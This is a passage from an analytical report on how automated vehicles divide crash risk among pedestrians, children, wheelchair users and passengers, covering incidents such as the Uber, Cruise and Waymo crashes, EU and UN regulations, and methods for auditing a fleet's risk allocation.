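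The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That design choice gave less protection to all such people, who may be most of the pedestrians crossing a wide road with few crosswalks.

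Another setting shifted risk more directly. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. The delay spared people in and behind the car from needless braking but increased the danger to anyone actually in the way. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions.

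The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management and Herzberg's decision to cross there among the contributing factors. The case therefore proves that the software had these gaps, but not that they were the main reason Herzberg died. It also provides very little evidence about present-day cars, which use different software.

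In November 2023 *The Intercept* reported on internal documents from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, in which staff warned that its cars might not take extra care around children. The company lacked data on things that children do and adults mostly don't, such as breaking away from a parent or falling over. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at about 45 km/h.

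Cruise replied that it had the lowest tolerance for contact with children and treated them as its highest safety priority. It estimated that its cars would have a potential collision with a child once in 300 million miles, and said that none had hit a child on the road. That record is weak evidence of safety because the fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Even if the real risk had been ten times the estimate, there would have been an 85 per cent chance of no collision over that distance. The documents are good evidence that staff knew of a gap in their testing, but they don't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous to children than human drivers are.

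A month earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a woman and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash normally protects other road users, but here it harmed the woman because the car had no correct information about where she was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and NHTSA later took action against the company for failing to report the crash fully.

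### Santa Monica and Noe Valley

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car, now empty, had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. It was passing a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign at 17 mph (27 km/h) when the girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap in the queue. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, walked to the kerb and had minor injuries.

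Early accounts of a crash are often wrong in detail. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's own investigation five days after the crash, describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The video that the NTSB reviewed shows the queue rather than a double-parked SUV.

Waymo says that its car slowed to 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact and that a human driver could not have braked as fast (Cota-Robles, 2026, *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica*). If that speed is right, braking removed almost 90 per cent of the car's kinetic energy. But the NTSB has not given an impact speed or a probable cause.

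NHTSA is instead asking whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much speed mattered. The limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) where the car hit her, but it had been 15 mph (24 km/h) until about 12 metres before. With the same braking over the same distance, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, and one doing 25 mph would have hit her at about 19 mph (31 km/h). This is only an illustration, because a slower car would have arrived a little later, when she was somewhere else.

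Both sides could therefore be right. The car may have reacted better than a person would, and a lower speed outside a school at half past eight might still have prevented the collision. Comparing the car with human drivers addresses the first point. The second is about how much delay a company should accept for an empty car, as this one was, to protect children the car cannot detect yet.

The girl is presumably one of Waymo's seven injured pedestrians. One child among seven is no evidence either way about whether the cars are worse at avoiding children.

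In San Francisco's Noe Valley in August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing as a Waymo began to pull away from a stop sign. Her father pushed the pushchair between her and the car, which stopped about 4 metres away. Maxwell reports that he believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had stopped before he stepped in. The father agrees that the car was displaying a signal that it was yielding, but he did not wait to see whether it would.

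No investigator has published a finding on this case. The car's video and speed log would probably settle whether it was moving when the father intervened, but only Waymo has them. If it was, finding out whether it would have stopped anyway would require a simulation with the same software. No injury count would include the risk the father took when he put himself in front of the car because he could not tell what it was going to do. In a slightly different situation, doing so could have injured him.

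Disabled campaigners have objected to driverless trials in London as well. The American statistics cannot show whether their objections are justified, because even if a fleet injured 93 per cent fewer pedestrians, nobody would know how many of those still injured were blind or used a wheelchair.

### Yielding at crossings

Cars fail to yield far more often than they injure anyone, so failures to yield could reveal differences between groups much sooner. There is little public evidence on how often robotaxis yield. In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, filmed Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a marked crossing near his home in San Francisco. The videos show that the software sometimes drove on when a pedestrian was waiting, but human drivers often don't stop either, and one man's videos from one crossing can't establish a yield rate for a fleet.

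Waymo also appears to have made its cars less hesitant. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that they had begun to drive more like New York taxis, and a Waymo manager said the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" to cope with busy streets. This could benefit several people at once, because a hesitant car holds up traffic and may confuse the driver behind, and rear-end collisions are Waymo's largest remaining category of injury crashes. But if assertive driving means moving off while somebody is still deciding whether to cross, part of the benefit comes from reducing the pedestrian's safety margin, and the risk would be greatest for people who are slow or can't see the car. The injury figures so far show no sign of harm from the change, but they include only seven pedestrian crashes, which is probably too few to detect it.

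School buses are a stricter test, because American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of this rule. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall has solved the problem. Passing a stopped bus usually hurts nobody, so almost none of these violations would appear in crash statistics, but they expose children in particular to a risk the law is meant to remove.

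No published experiment seems to have tested whether robotaxis yield equally to different people. Researchers could use robotaxis to repeat the Portland experiment on race. They would need about 390 encounters per group to detect a gap of the same size, 59 per cent against 49. In a city where robotaxis pass every few minutes, a small team could collect that many in a few weeks without anybody being hit.

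## Laws and official codes on weighing one person against another

In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between people by age, and in 2022 the European Union put a similar ban into binding law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements that a fully automated vehicle's driving system must meet to be approved. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, and vehicles that park themselves, but not driver-assistance systems that a human has to supervise.

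Two of its rules deal with weighing lives. "In the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", the driving system may not weight people by their personal characteristics. It also may not give the protection of people inside the vehicle priority over the protection of people outside it. Under a third rule, the car's strategy for avoiding collisions or making them less severe should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. This rule is weaker than the two bans because it uses "should" instead of "shall".

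*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026. It changed some definitions and added requirements for automated parking, but did not change these three rules.

### What counts as a personal characteristic

The regulation does not list the characteristics it has in mind. Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, an article from a law faculty, takes them to include age, gender, ethnicity and disability. That is the natural reading, but it doesn't settle how a planner may use such information. A person's contribution to the planner's score is roughly

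$$w \times p \times H$$

where $p$ is the probability of a collision, $H$ the expected harm and $w$ the weight that the software gives to that person's risk. A company that set a higher $w$ for younger people would plainly break the ban. But age can also affect $p$, because children run into the road more often, and $H$, because older people die more easily in a crash.

The table applies the ban's wording to facts that a planner might use. No court or authority is known to have ruled on any of them.

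| What the planner takes into account | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A higher value for a younger person's life | Yes |
| An older person's greater chance of dying if hit | Unclear, because it concerns both age and vulnerability |
| A child's tendency to run into the road | Probably not, because it changes the prediction and not the weight |
| A motorcyclist's helmet | Unclear |
| A pedestrian's decision to cross on red | Probably not, because conduct isn't a characteristic |
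| Whether someone is on foot, on a bicycle or in a car | Probably not, and the rule on vulnerability encourages it |
| The number of people at risk | No |

The last row means that the EU has not decided whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five. The second row matters more in practice. A planner whose harm estimate rose with age would leave older pedestrians more room, even with the same $w$ for everyone. Under a strict reading, that is weighting by age, though a more lenient lawyer would call it taking account of vulnerability. The regulation's own examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests its drafters had in mind how people travel rather than how frail they are. The Munich planner avoids the question by ignoring age, so it does not account for older people being easier to injure.

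It is also hard to tell from a car's behaviour whether it complies with the ban. Suppose a car passes between a child on one kerb and an adult on the other. One design predicts that the child is twice as likely to step out and gives both people the same weight. Another predicts the same probability for both and gives the child twice the weight. If a collision is expected to harm either person equally, the two designs score every path identically and the car drives the same way. The second design weights people by age and the first probably does not, so an inspector would have to examine the software to tell which one was legal.

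A learned driver may have no separate values for $w$, $p$ and $H$ to examine, and a ban on weighting is difficult to enforce if the system's maker cannot find the weights. Japan raised a related concern in October 2026 about systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record kept by a website that tracks vehicle rules, UN negotiators had built their new regulations around documents and monitoring more than pass-or-fail tests. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, Japan warned that these systems give little insight into their decisions and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

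### Extra caution near children

The ban could arguably have the unwelcome side effect of stopping a car from taking more care around children than around adults, because it prohibits "any weighting" and makes no exception for weights that protect someone. A planner also tends to use the same cost function all the time. If engineers double the weight on children's risk to make the car more careful in everyday traffic, the doubled weight will still apply when a collision becomes unavoidable, and could make the car steer towards an adult. The company could switch off the extra weight in an emergency, but the car would then be less careful around the child at the moment of greatest danger. A cautious legal department might prefer no such weight at all.

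On the other reading, the ban, which is in the part of the regulation on emergencies, applies only when every option endangers somebody's life. A car that slows down outside a school does so long before that point. The regulation also requires driving systems to anticipate the movements of pedestrians, including those hidden from view, and to reduce risk before a situation becomes critical.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the Commission's research centre, gives some support to this second reading. It uses driving past a school as an example of when a car should slow down, partly because children move unpredictably. But it offers no guidance on the ban itself or any other part of the emergency rules.

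The narrower reading seems right for speed. Driving slowly past a school lowers the risk to adults on the pavement as well as to children, so nobody is weighing one life against another. The strict reading has more force when giving a child extra room reduces somebody else's safety margin, as it does for the car between the two kerbs. In that case, a company could probably justify moving away from the child on the grounds that children are more likely to run out, but it could not justify moving further still on the grounds that the child has more years left to live.

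The same distinction applies to disability. The regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that a driving system may need to detect and respond to, so it can hardly forbid the software to recognise a wheelchair. Allowing more time for someone who crosses slowly responds to their speed and doesn't require any judgement about the value of their life.

### Gaps in detection

A car can treat groups very differently even if its code gives everyone the same weight. If the detector misses a pedestrian, that person's risk never enters the planner's score, which has the same effect as a weight of zero. A planner that relied on detections in single images by Faster R-CNN, one of the benchmarked detectors, would count about 74 per cent of the children and 95 per cent of the adults. Tracking and other sensors would change these figures, but the ban would not help in any case. It says a system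 "shall not provide for" weighting, which suggests that it covers only deliberate design choices, and designers do not intend their detectors to miss children.

Other parts of the regulation do apply to missed detections. A car must detect and respond appropriately to whatever is relevant to its driving, so an authority could refuse to approve one that failed to stop for a wheelchair user in a test. The regulation also lists missed detection as a possible source of unreasonable risk. But it defines unreasonable risk by the "overall level" of risk to occupants and other road users together, compared with human driving in similar services. A fleet that often missed wheelchair users could therefore meet that standard if it was safe enough for everybody else.

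Fear of the ban could make these miss-rate gaps harder to find. The ban restricts how the car drives and doesn't stop engineers from labelling test images by age or disability. But if a company removed all such information from its development work to be safe, it could no longer measure the gaps.

The 2026 requirements for automated parking come closer to addressing the problem, because they depend partly on a person's size. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The car must keep a safe distance based on an object of that size. In tests, it must stop for the object in up to eight places, including behind a bend and at the bottom of a ramp. It may not exceed 30 km/h.

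This kind of rule is promising because it makes a company state whom its system can detect, but the manufacturer chooses the size. If it specifies a child of 1.10 metres, the standard tests don't cover a toddler of 80 centimetres, although the car must still avoid hitting anyone in its path. The approval authority can ask for additional tests, and one with a smaller dummy would be an obvious choice. The rule also concerns only size, so it would not reveal a system that overlooks people because of their posture or clothes.

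### People inside and outside the car

The second ban rules out a car that puts its passengers first, at least in an emergency. This would exclude the "egoistic" end of the ethical knob that Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed. The ban still lets a manufacturer put people outside the car ahead of its passengers, so an altruistic car would comply, as would an impartial one.

In the example of the four paths past a cyclist, a car that adds up risks takes path D, close to the cyclist, only if it counts the passenger's risk more than four times as heavily as the cyclist's, which would clearly subordinate the cyclist. A car that counted the passenger's risk twice as heavily would break the rule just as clearly in its code, but it would take path A, as an impartial car would. Here too, a company could break the rule and the car's path would not show it.

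On path A, the cyclist bears 80 per cent of the risk, even though the car gives both people the same weight. If "subordinated" refers to the weight the car gives each person's safety, path A is acceptable. If it refers to the result, the car may have to move nearer the lorry and take path B. The first interpretation fits the wording better, because equal results would be impossible in most encounters between a car and a bicycle, but it leaves the cyclist with most of the danger.

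The regulation also makes a more practical trade-off between the safety of people inside a vehicle and those outside it. In vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, such as driverless buses, the combined acceleration from braking and steering may not normally exceed 2.4 metres per second squared, unless specific traffic rules provide otherwise. This limit prevents falls, but it means a bus travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop once it is braking, compared with 5 metres at 7 metres per second squared. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead when braking begins, the bus would hit them at the lower rate but stop in time at the higher one.

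The Commission accepts that harder braking may be appropriate in an emergency, depending on the risk to occupants and to others. It does not specify how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before a bus may brake hard enough to throw its passengers forward, and the manufacturer sets that threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the pedestrian bears more of the risk than the passengers, while a threshold of 10 per cent shifts more of it to the passengers.

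### Overall risk in the European and UN rules

Apart from these specific rules, the EU regulation mainly addresses total risk. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk "to vehicle occupants and other road users". This phrase could mean that each group must be at least as safe as with human drivers. The definition of unreasonable risk suggests otherwise, because it refers to a single overall level that covers both groups.

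Ciuffo and colleagues follow the definition. In their account, a manufacturer estimates the risk that remains in each type of situation, combines the results into one "global residual risk" and compares that with a threshold. They warn against simply adding up the figures, because the failures that matter tend to happen in rare conditions. They also suggest that authorities use the estimates to find the most dangerous situations and ask for further measures there. That could help children if school streets were among those situations, but it would not reveal a group whose extra risk was spread thinly over many situations.

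A footnote in the regulation offers one possible threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The figure comes from data on crashes involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure, such as injuries or collisions, if they can justify it. They may also set a separate target for pedestrians or children, but are not required to.

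The new UN rules also rely on an overall standard. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for authorities that approve vehicles, and it takes effect in every country that has joined the underlying agreement unless the country objects or opts out (United Nations, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with different systems, including the United States, which can write it into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US supported the new framework.

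According to Shoosmiths, a British law firm, a driving system under Regulation 185 must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and must not create unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users. This requires more than matching the average driver, but it applies to the system as a whole, so a car could meet the standard while improving safety much more for some people than for others.

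Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an American law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, quotes two requirements that concern individuals more directly. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the car "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The second requirement does not specify whose injuries take priority. A car could brake hard to reduce the severity for a cyclist, or steer away from a lorry to reduce it for its passenger, and arguably comply either way. The draft contained no numerical limits for choosing between the two.

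The first requirement would, in principle, protect everybody equally because it allows no trade-offs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, objected that no driving system can meet it, because sensors get blocked, people are unpredictable and vehicles need distance to stop. It asked the American regulator to use the test of unreasonable risk instead. The Alliance is right that the risk cannot reach zero. But its test would apply to overall risk instead of each collision, which would let a company offset harm to one person against safety for another.

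The Alliance also complained that the regulation does not define how well a competent and careful driver drives. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on this, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, with allowance for national differences. They could compare the car with a reference driver or check whether it behaves as a careful driver should. According to a later GlobalAutoRegs summary, authorities should not presume that any one approach is better.

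That choice may affect particular groups more than the drafters intended. If a company compares crash rates, a good average can hide a problem with children. Comparing behaviour requires the company to consider what a careful driver does when a child is standing at the kerb, and most people would say the driver slows down. NHTSA was asking about behaviour when it asked whether the Waymo in Santa Monica showed appropriate caution so close to a school. The guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

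### The United States and China

The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems in spring 2026, according to Sidley, and so no federal counterpart to the European ban. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before sale. The states set their own traffic laws and conditions for testing. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

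The new global regulation does not change American law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the UN if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt it. In July 2026 NHTSA instead began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance. It has proposed 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, accessible design and dealings with emergency services. Guidance on emergency services could reduce the danger to people waiting for a fire engine that a stationary robotaxi is blocking. None of the chapter titles mentions how risk is divided between road users.

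American law would also make the European ban hard to copy. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its car complies, and "no weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" is hard to measure. A limit on the gap between a car's detection rates for children and adults, or a braking test with a dummy in a wheelchair, would fit the American system better and would address unequal detection more directly than the European rule does.

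China has based a national regulation on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, as its representative told the UN working group in January 2026. Because the UN approach has spread, the choice between an overall test and a more demanding one now affects most large car markets.

### An overall test or a floor for every group

Engineers and regulators often call the overall test a positive risk balance, meaning that automated cars do less harm in total than human drivers would. A stricter test would require that no group of people be worse off. Invented figures show how they differ. Suppose that human drivers cause ten deaths in 100 million hours, which matches the EU's example threshold, and that two automated fleets could replace them:

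| Deaths per 100 million hours | Human drivers | Fleet 1 | Fleet 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Adult pedestrians | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Child pedestrians | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Both fleets pass the overall test, though two fewer people die under fleet 1. Only fleet 2 passes the stricter test, because fleet 1 doubles the number of children killed. Supporters of the overall test can point out that the two extra people who die under fleet 2 matter as much as the children. Hansson's criterion, that a system of risk-taking should work to the advantage of each person exposed to it, favours the stricter test, because it is hard to see what a child killed by fleet 1 would have gained from its passengers' safety.

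In practice a company rarely has to choose between two finished fleets. It could run fleet 1 more slowly near schools, or keep it off those streets at certain hours, and perhaps save the children without losing the other gains. The strongest practical reason for the stricter test is that it would push companies to make such changes before they expand. But the test would also delay expansion. If human drivers covered another 100 million hours during that delay, four more people would die than with fleet 1 unchanged.

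The stricter test still allows very unequal gains. Fleet 2 passes even though it makes adults safer and does nothing for children. The test also allows any unfairness already present in human driving to continue. If human drivers put Black pedestrians at greater risk, as the field experiments on yielding suggest they might, an automated fleet could copy that difference exactly and still pass, because nobody would be worse off than before.

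Comparing more groups also raises the chance that a safer fleet will look more dangerous for at least one of them. Suppose a fleet halves everyone's risk, and a regulator compares deaths in 20 groups, each of which would have had two deaths with human drivers. The fleet would cause an average of one death per group, but chance alone would produce three or more in at least one group about 81 per cent of the time. A regulator who rejected any fleet that caused more deaths in a group than human drivers would have caused would therefore usually reject this one, even though it had made everyone safer. A workable rule would name a few groups in advance, such as children and wheelchair users, and assess the fleet's safety for them partly through detection and braking tests, which can provide far more data than death counts.

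## How an allocation could be audited

If a regulator named a few groups in advance, an auditor would have to check how a fleet treats them. The auditor would need to establish which allocation of risk the maker intends, whether the cars drive that way, and whether any group is worse off than before. A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, its planner may weigh everyone's risk equally while its detector often misses children.

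### Risk transfer behind a good average

Most safety claims concern total risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lowering the total is necessary but not enough, because a lower total can hide a transfer of risk to people who are already vulnerable. They quote Goodall's example of a fleet that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which he thought might be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. They worry about groups including children, road workers, people with sensory or mobility impairments, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing.

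In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that robotaxi passengers never die but the risk to pedestrians triples. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and 7,522 of those who died in 2022 were pedestrians. Tripling the pedestrian deaths gives about 22,600, so total deaths would fall by more than 40 per cent while people who could not afford the taxis faced three times the danger. Koopman proposes several limits that a fleet must meet separately, including being no worse overall than human drivers and not substantively increasing the risk to any identifiable group. With a single weighted score, he argues, one group's gains could outweigh another's losses.

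His case depends largely on what the public will accept. People would probably be outraged in his example, but that would not prove the allocation unfair, and risk could be shifted onto a small group without anyone else noticing. Hansson's criterion is a better reason for the limit. An auditor would also need a numerical threshold for "substantively", such as a 10 per cent increase.

The choice of baseline can also hide a transfer of risk. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new car's emergency braking prevents more crashes than its automated driver adds. Suppose that human drivers would hit 100 pedestrians in the older cars a fleet replaces and 70 in the new cars, while the automated driver would hit 85 in the new cars. An audit should report both that the automated driver hits 15 per cent fewer pedestrians than human drivers in the older cars and that it hits 21 per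 cent more than human drivers in the new ones.

### A claim about who bears the risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* adds that the argument applies to "a specified environment", so a case for taxis in Phoenix would not cover driving in snow in Denver. A safety case starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and supports each with evidence.

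A claim about distribution might be that, in a given city, no named group of pedestrians faces more risk per encounter than it would with a careful human driver. It could rest on these narrower claims:

| Narrower claim | Evidence for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects each group in time to stop | Miss rates by group, distance and lighting, with all sensors and tracking | A much higher miss rate for one group, or too few examples to tell |
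| The planner leaves each group enough room | Declared weights and limits, and matched simulations | Choices that don't fit the declared weights |
| The car brakes for each group | Track tests with varied dummies | Hitting one dummy but not another in the same position |
| A careful driver would do no better | Human results for each group in similar scenes | A baseline that averages all pedestrians together |
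| All this remains true in service | Encounters and near misses by group | A new pattern after a software update |

The comparison with a human driver is probably the hardest part, because each group needs its own baseline. Suppose careful drivers hit an average of 10 pedestrians per million dangerous encounters, but only 5 per million when the pedestrian is a child, because they slow down when they see one. A fleet that hits 8 per million in every group would be safer than careful drivers on average but 60 per cent more dangerous to children.

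The company also has to state which harms count. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU regulation defines "unreasonable" risk without defining risk or safety, so people can agree that a car should be safe but mean different things by "safe". If the company's claim covers only collisions, a robot that leaves a wheelchair user stranded in the road does not count against that claim.

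Koopman (2024) questions whether the usual definition of a safety case suits self-driving cars, since it assumes a given operating environment, but real streets change and are never fully described. This is a good reason to add a claim about what the car does when it encounters somebody unlike anyone in its tests. It doesn't seem a reason to abandon safety cases, because any other form of assurance would face the same problem.

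### What the standards require

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers how to build and evaluate a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists topics for the safety case to address, but describes these requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add others. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and has no requirements on the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. A company can therefore build its safety case properly, conform to the standard and still divide risk unfairly.

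*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that a company's risk target account for how risk is distributed, including whether vulnerable road users face more of it. The company could write that target into a UL 4600 safety case, where an auditor could test it.

ISO/TS 5083 (*Road vehicles*, April 2025) is a technical specification that deals more with design and testing. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* treats it as complementary to UL 4600. The specification has clauses on choosing risk acceptance criteria, monitoring cars in service and managing changes, but no clause heading refers to particular groups of road users. It also exempts any system already in operation or under development when it came out, which would include the robotaxis then on the road. ISO listed it for revision in December 2025, so the committee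 could add a requirement on the distribution of risk.

The most direct guidance is in ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), which concerns the ethics of automated vehicles. It recommends that assessors state in advance which ethical framework they will use and explain how independent they are of the company. But it applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere, not to taxis restricted to certain cities. It sets no requirements for outcomes, and companies can certify themselves.

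ISO 39003 also includes sample rules for an unavoidable collision. The car should ignore age, gender and physical or mental status, and protect the larger number of people. If the numbers are about equal, it should take evasive action for whoever it detected first. Whether someone is on foot or in a car makes no difference.

Giving priority to the first person detected would favour people the car can detect from farther away. In the earlier camera example, an adult became large enough to detect at 35 metres and a child at 22. A car at 50 km/h takes almost a second to cover the difference. If both were standing in the road at the same distance, the car would detect the adult first and give the adult priority. The rule doesn't mention age, so an auditor who only read the rules would miss this preference.

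Another sample rule would let a car block a vehicle that is about to hit a vulnerable road user, unless this would harm the car's own passengers. The exception may conflict with the EU's ban on putting occupants first, so the auditor has to state which document the fleet is supposed to follow.

### Ways to test the claim

The simplest start is for the company to disclose its weights, risk limits, detection thresholds and response times. For a driving system trained by machine learning, it would also disclose the points the system earned in training or the instructions given to its raters. Goodall cites Hansson's distinction between the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. A useful disclosure would list all three groups for common manoeuvres, such as passing a cyclist.

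A company can disclose only the choices it recognises as choices. In the Munich planner, changing an exponent from 25 to 10 moved the car to a different path past the cyclist, but an engineer might consider the exponent a technical constant and not disclose it. Under ISO 39003, companies are expected to publish some driving rules and keep others secret. The secret ones are presumably those for low-level decisions and manoeuvres, which may determine who gets the extra half-metre.

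In a matched simulation, the auditor runs the same scene twice and changes only the person, much as FairYield's text test changed only the description. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 dangerous scenes with an adult, then again with a child on the same path. The car hits the child in 60 scenes and the adult in 40, and 30 scenes are in both counts. If the adults and children had been in unrelated scenes, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 100. With matched scenes, the auditor can compare the 30 in which the car hit only the child with the 10 in which it hit only the adult. Chance would produce so uneven a split about twice in 1,000 times, so matching gives a clearer answer.

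This method requires access to the company's software and a realistic simulator. If the simulator gives the planner a perfect list of nearby objects, the test cannot reveal a detection gap. If it generates camera images and laser reflections instead, someone has to check that a simulated wheelchair reflects light as a real one does. Sidley notes that the draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. The auditor should also repeat the test with simulated children who run and stop as real children do, because a simulated child who walks like an adult does not test how the car responds to those movements.

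Track tests with varied dummies do not depend on a simulator's accuracy, but each run takes time. If a car stops for a wheelchair dummy six times out of six, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the testers would need 59 runs without a failure. They would need more runs at night, in rain and with a dummy that uses a cane. Track tests are therefore better for confirming a weakness that simulations have suggested than for searching for one.

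Monitoring near misses covers situations that nobody thought to simulate. The auditor needs a fixed definition of a near miss, such as coming within one second of a collision, and a record of each person's group and the number of encounters. Suppose a fleet has one near miss with a pedestrian every 100,000 miles. Collecting the 110 events needed to detect a doubled risk for a tenth of pedestrians would then take 11 million miles rather than billions.

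A car cannot log a near miss with a person it never detected. Suppose that over equal numbers of encounters, children have 120 near misses and adults have 100. If the car records 74 per cent of the children's and 95 per cent of the adults', the log will contain 89 near misses for children and 95 for adults, and children will appear slightly safer. To correct this, the auditor could have people review a random sample of the raw recordings, or compare the log with video from roadside cameras. Even a complete log would only approximate the risk of injury, because a near miss that only frightens one person could knock over someone with a walker.

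### Inferring weights from choices

An auditor can also estimate how a planner weighs two people's risks from the trades it accepts. Suppose its score is the cyclist's risk plus $w$ times the passenger's risk. If the car moves away from a cyclist and towards a lorry, the passenger's extra risk, multiplied by $w$, cannot be more than the cyclist's gain:

$$w \leq \frac{\text{fall in the cyclist's risk}}{\text{rise in the passenger's risk}}$$

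If the car declines the trade, $w$ must be at least that ratio. Each choice gives only a bound, but several together can narrow the range. In these invented encounters, the risks are in millionths:

| Encounter | Passenger's risk if the car moves over | Cyclist's risk if the car moves over | What the car does | Bound on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −3 | Moves over | At most 1.5 |
| 2 | +4 | −3 | Stays | At least 0.75 |
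| 3 | +3 | −3.6 | Moves over | At most 1.2 |
| 4 | +5 | −4.5 | Stays | At least 0.9 |

The weight must lie between 0.9 and 1.2. This is consistent with a company's claim that it counts both people equally, but not with a claim that it counts the cyclist's risk twice as heavily as the passenger's.

The inference can go wrong if the planner's scores include a factor the auditor left out. Suppose moving over also causes a short delay, which the planner treats as equivalent to 1.5 millionths of risk. The bound from encounter 3 becomes (3.6 − 1.5) / 3, or 0.7, and the bound from encounter 4 becomes 0.6. The planner then counts the passenger's risk about a third less than the cyclist's, although the auditor concluded that it counted them equally. The car's risk estimates may also differ from the auditor's. The company could remove most of this uncertainty by recording the paths the planner rejected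 and their scores.

If no single weight fits all the choices, the planner may use fixed limits or ranked rules, or it may be a learned system without a stable weight. The auditor could also compare the ranges of weights for different groups. A car that accepts less passenger risk to protect wheelchair users than to protect other pedestrians is treating the two groups differently, but the auditor would still have to find out whether the planner or the detector causes the difference.

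Outside researchers have carried out parts of such an audit. IIHS researchers published tests of pedestrians' clothing in 2025 and an independent comparison of Waymo's crashes with human drivers' in 2026. FairYield tested language models for bias, also in 2026. All three projects examined behaviour or outcomes, but none compared its results with an allocation a company had declared.

### Trade secrets, privacy and updates

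Companies keep most of their driving software secret, so outsiders cannot confirm which detectors car makers use, as IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* points out. This secrecy doesn't justify skipping an audit, because an auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, inspect the planner, and publish only the range for $w$ and the miss rates by group, which don't reveal how a detector works. The harder problem is that a company may choose and pay its own auditor, who has a reason to please the company to be hired again. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company for the audit.

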